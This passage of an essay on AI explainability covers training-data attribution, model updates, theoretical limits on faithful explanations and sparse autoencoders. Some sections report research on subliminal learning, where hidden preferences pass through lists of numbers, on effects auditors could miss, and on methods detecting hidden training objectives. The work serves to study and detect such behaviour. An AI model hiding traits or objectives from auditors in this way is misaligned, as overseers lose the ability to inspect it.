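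The scores mostly failed on facts. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact, only 19 per cent mentioned both places or people that the fact connects, while 66 per cent mentioned only one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the top ten had the right construction, but for words like "himself" and "herself" only 30 per cent did, compared with 100 per cent for an ordinary keyword search.

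The results on facts are only partly due to the scores. Removing the supporting sentences reduced the model's accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covers well by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 per cent. The drop was small partly because the test was multiple-choice, and a model trained without any mention of Warsaw is less likely to pick it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But models also learn indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models learned the unusual construction "a beautiful five days" from related phrases, even though the researchers had removed every instance of it. An explanation of such an output would have to cite many sentences, none of which contains what the model learned.

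### Looking for the same words

Liu and colleagues took a more direct approach with OLMoTrace, which searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for passages that appear word for word in the model's answer. The tool sorts the data alphabetically in advance, starting from every position in the text, so that it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matches, keeps those with the least common words, and ranks the documents that contain them by how well they fit the question and answer. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

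When OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data, along with the address of the original web page, so the user could judge whether the page was trustworthy. In another case, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one of the calculations, that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things out of 10, in the post-training data.

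The tool largely answers the objection that the data are too large to search. But a match does not show that the document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read it that way. OLMo may have memorized the number 210 from that document or calculated it, and the match would look the same either way. The tool can also miss the real source if the wording has changed. When *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables, it no longer ranked the true source first for longer passages, because each new name interrupted the match.

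### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Keyword searches and word-for-word matches both assume that training data resemble what the model learns from them. An experiment that Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and others published in 2025 shows that this assumption can fail completely. They called the effect subliminal learning, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 192, 437, 362.
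2. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent without this training. Someone who read all of the student's training data would have found only numbers.

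In the original experiment, the teacher's preference for owls passed to the student only when both started from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. The same weights in a network affect many different outputs, so whatever gives the teacher its preference also slightly changes the numbers it produces. If the student starts from the same weights, training it to produce those numbers tends to move its weights toward the teacher's, and it picks up the preference too.

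Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found some transfer even between small models with different starting weights, training data or architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students were more likely to name the animal than any student in a comparison group, and their probability of naming it typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19 per cent of students exceeded the whole comparison group, and the typical rise was less than 1 percentage point.

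Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the first number in each reply. This preserved between 40 and 92 per cent of the effect in one family of models, but at most 36 per cent in another. A statistician could therefore have noticed something unusual about the numbers, but the frequencies would not have suggested a link to owls.

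What a student learns depends on the training method as well as the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3 per cent of the time when training could adjust all the weights freely, and 87 per cent of the time when a common technique called LoRA restricted training to a very simple kind of adjustment. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect exists only because of LoRA, but both Feng's and Tang's teams have since produced it without LoRA.

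Nief and colleagues' other main finding is that the effect can depend on the student's instructions, which makes it harder to detect. In one test, a student named wolves 50 per cent of the time when its instructions began with the same standard sentence as in training, but only 13 per cent of the time without that sentence. The untrained model's rate was 9 per cent, so an auditor who left the sentence out would have seen almost no effect.

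### Causes that are not reasons

Influence scores can trace preferences like those seen in subliminal learning back to the training data surprisingly well. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a small Llama model on numbers from a random number generator rather than a teacher model. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. When they trained the model again without the 27 per cent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, it named elephants 80 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent before any training. Skipping the same share of numbers at random made little difference, and skipping those that favoured elephants brought the rate down to almost zero.

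In this case the researchers knew which training data caused the answer, and proved it by changing that data. Yet nothing in the numbers explains why a model would prefer elephants. The numbers that produced the preference also varied between models, and between training runs of the same model with different seeds.

The doctor's earlier patients are part of what led the doctor to the diagnosis. They are also evidence that it is correct, because people with the same symptoms often have the same illness. Data attribution tries only to find the documents that led the model to its output. Whether those documents are also evidence for the output depends on their content. A sentence that says Paris is the capital of France is evidence for the answer "Paris", while one that merely mentions Paris may make the model more likely to give that answer without giving anyone a reason to believe it. OLMoTrace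 has the opposite problem, since the web page about the Space Needle is good evidence for the answer even if the model learned the fact elsewhere.

The premise is right about many outputs of large language models, but mostly for reasons other than size. The influence on an output is often spread over many documents, and the most influential ones may have no bearing on whether the output is correct. Whole categories of data can be more useful as explanations than single documents. Barez and colleagues describe models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered out text related to dangerous biology before training. The models did not acquire this knowledge, and the absence of that text is a true and easily understood explanation of why they can't answer such questions.

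The premise is also much weaker for a network like the bank's. Its training data consist of a limited number of past loans with named entries such as income and missed payments, so retraining may be feasible and people can read the results. If the loans with the most influence on a refusal came from borrowers with similar incomes and recent defaults, they would give the applicant a reason for it, much as earlier patients do for the doctor's patient. The applicant could accept the comparison or argue that it was unfair. If the loans shared only the last digits of an account number with the application, the applicant would have strong grounds to contest the refusal, because that similarity is no reason to refuse a loan.

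## Explaining models that change

A customer refused a loan in March may not ask why until June, and by then the bank may have replaced its network. The premise that explanations go out of date because models change generalises from cases like this. But "the model changes" can mean that its weights are still being updated during use, that the developer has released a new version, that the model now has different information to work with, or that it gives different answers to the same question. Each of these affects an explanation differently.

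### What changes and what stays fixed

Developers update models partly because the world changes after the training data are collected. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a celebrity who falls ill with a rare disease. Many more people then ask to be tested for it, and a diagnostic model trained on the earlier mix of patients becomes less accurate. Developers can update the model continuously with new data, but an explanation of it could then be out of date within days. They can instead retrain it from time to time, which keeps the weights fixed between updates.

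Continuous updating is uncommon in medicine, where people often want explanations. At the end of 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI in medical devices on the US market was "locked", meaning it could not change in use. In Europe, a significant change can trigger a new assessment of the device. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model. Language models' weights are also generally fixed during use. When a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation, it is using the earlier messages, which are part of its input.

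Developers much more often replace a model and keep the product's name. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview and found differences that nobody had documented before. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

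A product can also change while its weights stay the same. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, as well as the underlying model, among the things that can change. If an assistant searches the medical literature before it answers, a new article can change its answer. An explanation of how the model uses the articles it finds would still hold, but the new answer would be based on a different article.

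### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The same request often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token.

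One cause is rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, but to 101 if it adds the two 0.4s first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process several people's requests together, and that the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The answer to a question may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

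*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies another cause, which can operate even when a request runs alone. Servers often save time by reusing stored results for the beginning of a prompt, which changes how many tokens they process at once. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when researchers changed only the software that ran the model.

The variation mostly matters when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied across several models and types of chip. The variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a bank's language model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.52 and "approve" 0.48, a faithful explanation of the refusal would have to include the near tie and the possibility that chance settled it. The customer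 could understand that explanation, though they would probably think this a bad way to decide on a loan.

### What happens to an explanation when the weights change

Retraining can change how a network works without changing its outputs. In the small network for sorting objects, h1 counted how many of two properties an object had, and h2 was active only when it had both. A retrained version might do the same job like this:

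- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

| Object | Old h1 | Old h2 | New h1 | New h2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cylinder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now h1 detects red cylinders and h2 detects blue boxes, and neither counts anything. The old explanation is false of the new version, but no test on these four objects would reveal this. A test on an unfamiliar object, halfway between red and blue and halfway between a cylinder and a box, would reveal it, because x1 and x2 are then both 0.5, and the old version outputs 1 while the new one outputs 0. Other changes, such as doubling the weights into the old h1 and halving the one out of it, leave the explanation true because h1 still counts properties.

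Researchers have observed both kinds of change in language models by comparing checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The pattern of activation for a concept can differ from one checkpoint to the next, so a probe trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, as Barez and colleagues note. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list of features for all the checkpoints, with a separate pattern for each feature at each checkpoint. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies the idea to the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for each token. The length of a feature's pattern at a checkpoint then shows how strongly the feature affects the scores of its tokens.

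*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow Pythia-1B from its first billion tokens of training to 286 billion. Many early features detected particular tokens, while later ones covered whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This development continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so test scores alone would not have shown that the model was still changing.

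Barez and colleagues describe further studies in which features kept drifting after their meaning had settled, and eventually stabilised. In some cases, an algorithm stayed the same while the parts of the network that carried it out changed. In others, the parts changed function. For example, some attention heads that at first continued repeated sequences by copying later came to represent the task shown by the examples in a prompt. An explanation that names particular heads is therefore more likely to go out of date than one that describes the algorithm.

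These studies cover a model's main training. Later updates to a finished model often change its weights less. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that a model trained to reason at length mostly learns when to use mechanisms it already had. The researchers test this by adding interpretable components to the original model and measuring how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. If this is right, an explanation of one of these mechanisms could still hold after the update, but an explanation of when the model uses it would not.

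### Comparing two versions

Someone who has explained one version of a model may not have to start again with the next. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares explaining a new version to reviewing software, where programmers read the changes instead of the whole program. It extends crosscoders to models with different architectures, since new releases often change the architecture.

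However, comparing features between versions of a model can mislead. Fine-tuning may rotate the pattern for "sport" without changing what the network does with it, and current methods cannot distinguish such a rotated feature from a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore treat features that seem to belong to only one version as hypotheses that need causal tests. In such tests, researchers have intervened on features that became more active after fine-tuning and identified some that are responsible for misaligned behaviour.

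*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions without using features. It runs both on the same ordinary text, compares the scores they give to every possible next token, and collects the tokens whose scores changed consistently. For example, if a developer fine-tuned a model on cake recipes, words about baking might score slightly higher even in a news story. *Diff Mining* detected hidden training objectives in harder settings where an earlier method had failed. One method used to compare the two Gemini releases needed even less access, because a language model read both versions' answers and proposed differences. This shows how the answers changed but not what changed inside the model.

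None of this necessarily helps a doctor who enters the same symptoms before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. Hatherley calls this problem update opacity. Experts cannot tell by inspection why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. This is a form of Søgaard's inference-opacity, but Hatherley argues that the usual explanations cannot reduce it, because they cover only the current version. That claim is a little too strong, since someone who still has the old version can explain both outputs and compare them. But if both explanations are approximate, the difference between them may come from the approximations rather than the update.

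Human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley answers this objection by arguing that people can ask an expert what has changed, and that one update to a model can affect millions of decisions.

### Testing whether an old explanation still applies

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks carry out a task by the same algorithm, even if nobody has worked out what the algorithm is. They alter parts of a network that make no difference to the task, which produces variants that must share its algorithm. They then check whether the original's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. The test does this in both directions and repeats it n times:

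score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here s is the number of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If this is true of all 2n comparisons, the score is 0. If it is true of half of them, as expected by chance, s equals n and the score is 1, so the activations provide no evidence that the two networks use different algorithms.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorts and the other counts averaged 0.01.

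They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models solve this one way and Pythia models another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

A bank could in principle run such a test after every update and keep its old explanation if the score stayed high. But the test requires knowing which parts of the network don't matter for the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva got this information from earlier studies of the same task, and no such studies exist for most of what a large model does.

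### Keeping the version that made the decision

The best reply to the premise is that a past decision does not change. If the bank stores the version of the network that refused the customer, along with the application and the settings, an expert can study the refusal years later, using methods that may not exist yet. For a language model, the record must also include the full prompt, any documents or tool results the model received, and the seed for its random choices. A copy of Kimi K3 would take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, but its developer needs only one copy per version, however many decisions the model makes.

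Exact replay is possible but not automatic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specially written software whose outputs are identical down to the last bit across repeated runs and changing batches. The serving program SGLang has such a mode, but operators must switch it on. OpenAI lets customers set a seed and gives them a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes on its side, but warns that identical requests may still get slightly different outputs. Where exact replay is impossible, saved token probabilities would at least show whether the decision was close.

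The reply depends on someone keeping the records, and customers cannot keep them if the company holds the weights. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists inadequate logs among the causes of the problem. It adds that even good records may not help a doctor with no time to read them in an emergency.

Record-keeping also helps only with past outputs. Hatherley quotes a standard example of a counterfactual explanation, in which a bank tells a customer that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. If the customer's income has risen to £45,000 by the following year, but the bank has retrained its network, the new version may still refuse the loan. The explanation was true of the version that made the decision, but the customer needed to know how the bank would decide next time. Regulators who approved the system because of a global explanation face the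 same problem, as do doctors who have learned from experience when to trust a program. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and a model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the people adjusted.

Limiting what an update may change is a partial remedy. Developers can measure a new version's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest telling users about a change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system, since a notice about every change would overwhelm them.

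### Planned changes to medical devices

US regulation of medical devices shows how a regulator can control a changing model without demanding an explanation of each change. Manufacturers traditionally needed a new submission for every significant modification. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), first finalised in December 2024, sets out an alternative. The manufacturer describes in advance what it plans to modify, how it will develop and test the modifications, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

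Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, has gone through this process. Version 1 used one kind of network and only the scan. Version 2 adds a second kind, which also takes in the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Version 2 detected 44.6 per cent of the cases of the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly ruled it out in 88.0 per cent of the other patients, up from 86.6 per cent. It easily met the plan's requirement that it be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

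The two versions agreed on 290 of the patients. Together, these figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. It therefore got right 220 of the 222 patients that version 1 had got right, a compatibility of 99 per cent. This is reassuring about the update as a whole, but it does not explain why the program now gets those two patients wrong. "Fibresolve" also now refers to more than one model, because the program fell back on version 1 for the 29 of the 300 patients who had no measurement of lung capacity.

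The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change does not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented it at the initial assessment. The Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices to August 2028. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. Freyer and colleagues see a more basic limit in such plans, because they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, which excludes a model that keeps learning from whatever data it receives.

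## Whether an explanation can be both short and faithful

If a bank keeps the exact version of the network that refused a customer, the network to be explained no longer changes. According to the remaining premise, any explanation of it will still fail, because none can be both faithful and short enough for a person to take in. Several recent papers try to prove limits of this kind mathematically, but their results depend on how they define an explanation.

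### Measuring complexity and performance

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. One line of code can print "01" repeated a million times, so that text has very low complexity despite being two million characters long. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record, because most sequences of bits don't. There are 2^n sequences of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand can have such a program.

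Conditional complexity, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it also receives x. If y is the text x in capital letters, C(y | x) is small however long x is. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Such lengths are useful in proofs, but no algorithm can calculate them in general, so we can't rely on them to measure the complexity of a real task.

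Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the right output. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines it as 1/Q(y | x), where Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives the whole output y for the input x. If a model gives each of the ten tokens in the right answer a probability of 1/2, the answer has a probability of 1/1,024 and a perplexity of 1,024, so its log perplexity in base 2 is 10 bits. Researchers often quote perplexity per token instead, which would be 2 here. A model that is certain of the right answer has a log perplexity of 0.

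### A minimum length for complete explanations

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wants. They prove that for any model, any input x, any output y and any completely faithful explanation e of the model's response to x,

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

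Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the maximum number of bits per character (7 for plain English text), and c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output. The term with the factor 2 is small, so the log perplexity plus the length of the explanation must be roughly at least the complexity of the right output. This also holds on average over many inputs. If a task is complex and a model does it well, a complete explanation has to be long.

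The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces y from x. If the probabilities of the outputs are known, likely outputs can be given short codes and unlikely ones long codes, as Morse code uses a single dot for E. An output with probability Q gets a code of about −log Q bits. The program contains the explanation and the code for y, which it decodes to print y. Its length is that of the explanation plus −log Q(y | x), plus a fixed amount for the decoder and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. This total must be at least C(y | x), which is by definition the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

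Suppose a model has memorised a random seven-digit phone number for each of a million names, and someone gives it all the names as one input. The correct output is seven million random digits, with a complexity of about 23 million bits. If the model gives each correct number a probability of 0.99, its log perplexity for the whole output is only about 14,500 bits. A complete explanation of its response therefore needs about 23 million bits, or 3.3 million characters. At the average reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, 238 words per minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read it. Remembering it would be much harder, since the world record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits.

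### How far this limit reaches

The result is much weaker for a single yes-or-no decision. A very short program can print "refuse" for every applicant, so this output has almost no complexity and the inequality sets no useful minimum on the explanation's length. More generally, an output's complexity can't be much greater than its length, so for a single input the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the output. Someone who can read a chatbot's answer could also read an explanation of that length.

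For a single applicant, the explanation "refuse with probability 0.9, approve with probability 0.1" counts as completely faithful, although it gives no reason for the refusal. Suzuki and Wang note that their result also covers a model's internal workings if the activations count as part of the output. Even a yes-or-no decision then has a very long output, and a complete explanation of it may have to be long too. But an applicant does not need an explanation detailed enough to recalculate every activation.

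Complexity that comes from chance doesn't lengthen the explanation either. A model predicting a million fair coin tosses can do no better than give heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. The complexity of the right output and the log perplexity are both about a million bits, and "each side has a probability of 1/2" is a complete explanation of the model. Whether borrowers repay their loans is also partly chance. The limit matters only where a model accurately predicts things that no short program could produce, as with the phone numbers.

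Language probably contains a great deal of this kind of complexity, because it includes many facts that nobody could derive from one another. Suzuki and Wang cannot calculate how much, and they treat the claim as a hypothesis. It is supported by the history of text generation, which did not work well until models became very large.

AlphaGo Zero shows that an explanation can be short and faithful but still useless. It learned from nothing but the rules of Go, so a program containing the rules, the training code and the seeds for its random choices could recreate the final weights, if the training run was exactly repeatable. This program would be a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense, and it would be short compared with the network's weights. But a Go player would have to rerun 4.9 million games of self-play to learn anything from it about a particular move. Kolmogorov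 complexity ignores computing time, which Suzuki and Wang list as a limitation of their work. They treat shortness as necessary for understanding, but not sufficient.

It is debatable whether an explanation even needs to be short. Engineers divide an aircraft's documentation among themselves, and each group understands its own part, so nobody has to read all of it. A long explanation of a network could work the same way if people could understand its parts separately, but it would not help a customer who has to understand the whole explanation alone.

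The theorem does allow an explanation that is short and true but incomplete. In the phone number example, "The model recalls the number it memorised for that name" is true and covers all million names in one sentence, but nobody could work out a number from it. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that are important for its use, and they advise regulators to assume that explanations will be incomplete. The alternative is to use a simpler model and accept worse performance. If the task is simple enough, performance may not suffer at all, which is part of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using readable models instead of explaining black boxes.

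### Simpler models as explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. Rao's "complexity gap theorem" is that a model with significantly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the original must differ from it on at least one input. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the two models agreed on every input, they would be the same function and so have the same complexity.

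The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will be wrong about at least one input. A ten-rule summary of the bank's network could be right about every application the bank will ever receive and wrong only about an applicant with a negative age. Rao nevertheless concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Because the theorem sets no minimum error rate, that conclusion follows only if even one error on any possible input counts as more than negligible.

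Rare errors can still be important if someone looks for them, as the attacks on KataGo with rings of stones showed.

Rao also shows that, for any limit on complexity, the best local explanation, which covers only the model's behaviour near one input, has an error no larger than the largest error of the best global explanation. This is because the global explanation also applies near that input.

### The argument from expert systems

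Cheng (2026) makes a more ambitious argument in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. A full explanation of a large language model would be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Such a set would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s whose developers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist and that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly those that rules cannot capture.

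The rules people managed to write after interviewing specialists were weaker than language models, but that does not show that every possible set of rules would be. Søgaard points out that networks can generally be translated into decision trees, and such a tree is a counterexample because it consists of if-then rules and has all the network's abilities. Cheng could correctly answer that nobody can read a tree with more branches than there are atoms in the universe, but that is an argument about size. We can infer little from the failure of expert systems about how small an adequate set of rules could be, a question Suzuki and Wang's inequality addresses directly.

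Cheng also denies that size is the real obstacle. In a story from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, Cook Ding carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his knife depends on the gap between the bones, the force of the cut and many other factors, which all depend on one another. Cheng argues that discrete rules cannot capture variables that interact continuously. But equations can. The planets continuously pull on one another, and Newton's law of gravitation describes the pull between any two of them in one line. A network's weights are also discrete, since a computer stores them as finite strings of digits.

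Even if no set of rules could cover everything a model does, each valuable ability might still have its own explanation, so the conclusion would not follow. For example, researchers could describe in a few sentences how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. Cheng accepts that local and approximate explanations are valuable for science and safety, and rejects only the aim of explaining a model completely.

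### Why scores for each input can mislead

Many tools for explaining a single output use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution. ("Feature" here means an input such as income, not a pattern of activation.) SHAP, one of the most popular methods, takes the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output for a comparison group, called the baseline. It then divides this difference among the inputs according to how much the output changes, on average, when each input's value becomes known.

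The scores are short, but they may leave the customer's question unanswered. Suppose two banks each use a model whose only input is income and whose output is the probability of approval. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is two people who earn £10,000 and £50,000.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| £25,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
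| £35,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| £50,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The baseline average is 0.40 in both models, so income gets a score of +0.10 in both. But a raise to £35,000 would help the applicant at one bank and hurt them at the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem extends to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including the common methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, there are two models that respond in those ways but for which the method gives that input the same score. No rule for inferring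 the model's response from the score can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the customer is asking about, and that the models are flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that range. Neural networks with ReLUs are usually this flexible. SHAP works well for a purely linear model, which isn't.

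A result about guarantees doesn't show how the methods perform on networks used in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to an input. Simpler methods that look only at how the model behaves on inputs similar to the applicant's sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

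They suggest deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model many times with different inputs. For the applicant in the example, a single extra run is enough. "With an income of £35,000, your probability of approval would have been 0.45" is both short and faithful to the model's behaviour. The theorem therefore rules out relying on one popular kind of local explanation, but not local explanations in general.

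### When short explanations are hard to find

A short and faithful explanation may exist but take too long to find. Suppose a network always refuses a loan applicant with three missed payments and an income below £15,000, whatever else is on the form. These two entries are then a sufficient reason for the refusal. A form with 50 entries has 2^50 sets of entries, about a quadrillion, and the shortest sufficient reason could be any of them.

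*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that Pablo Barceló and others proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P is not equal to NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still for neural networks, because even checking one candidate requires showing that no combination of values for the other entries changes the network's decision.

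A customer may ask for the smallest set of entries that could be changed to reverse a refusal, instead of asking what guarantees it. An algorithm can find this set in polynomial time for a decision tree, but the problem is NP-hard for a neural network.

Bassan and colleagues study a looser kind of sufficient reason, which only has to keep the output the same with a certain probability, such as 95 per cent, measured on a fixed dataset. They look for a set of inputs from which nothing can be removed without the probability falling below that level. Finding such a set for one applicant is NP-hard, but surprisingly, finding one that works on average across the whole dataset takes only polynomial time, even for neural networks.

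The global problem is easier because adding an input to the set never lowers the average probability. An algorithm can therefore start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time, as long as the rest are still sufficient. For one applicant, an extra input can lower the probability, so a set may be insufficient even if a smaller set inside it is sufficient. This does not contradict Suzuki and Wang, because a global explanation of this kind only lists the inputs that matter, without describing how the network uses them.

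Similar questions arise in the search for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that carry out one behaviour. A 2025 paper by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham deals with the computational complexity of finding them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this paper, and Bassan and colleagues cite it as evidence that explanations with guarantees usually become harder to find as models become more complex.

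These hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, unlike the theorems of Suzuki and Wang, Rao, and Bilodeau and colleagues. NP-hardness is an obstacle only if P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Some other lower bounds rely on the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) describes how AI disproved it. That removes the support for any limit on finding explanations that relied on the hypothesis, but it doesn't affect the NP-hardness results.

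Hardness results also concern the worst case, so the bank's network may still be easier to explain. The customer may not need the shortest possible reason either. If five entries are enough to guarantee the refusal, a list of six that also guarantees it is still a good explanation.

The premise is therefore true only if "faithful" means "complete". A regulator cannot expect a short document that lets readers predict everything a capable network will do on a complex task. But an explanation can accurately describe part of what the network computes, and none of these theorems rules out a short, accurate answer to a customer's question about one decision.

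## How much of a network can be reverse-engineered

The theorems about long explanations do not rule out a true but partial account of what a network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such accounts by reverse-engineering a trained network into parts and steps that people can understand. If this worked well enough, an expert could tell the refused loan applicant what happened inside the bank's network to produce the refusal, even though the code, the weights and most of the training data contained no reasons for it. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from this kind of research.

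### Splitting activations into features

Because of superposition, a single unit usually takes part in many features, so researchers need a way to pull the features apart. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

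z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer of the model, z has one value for each feature, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. There are usually many times more features than units. Each column of W_dec is the pattern of activation for one feature. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights to lower

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many texts. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the values of all the features and multiplies the total by λ, a constant that sets how strongly training pushes most of them to 0.

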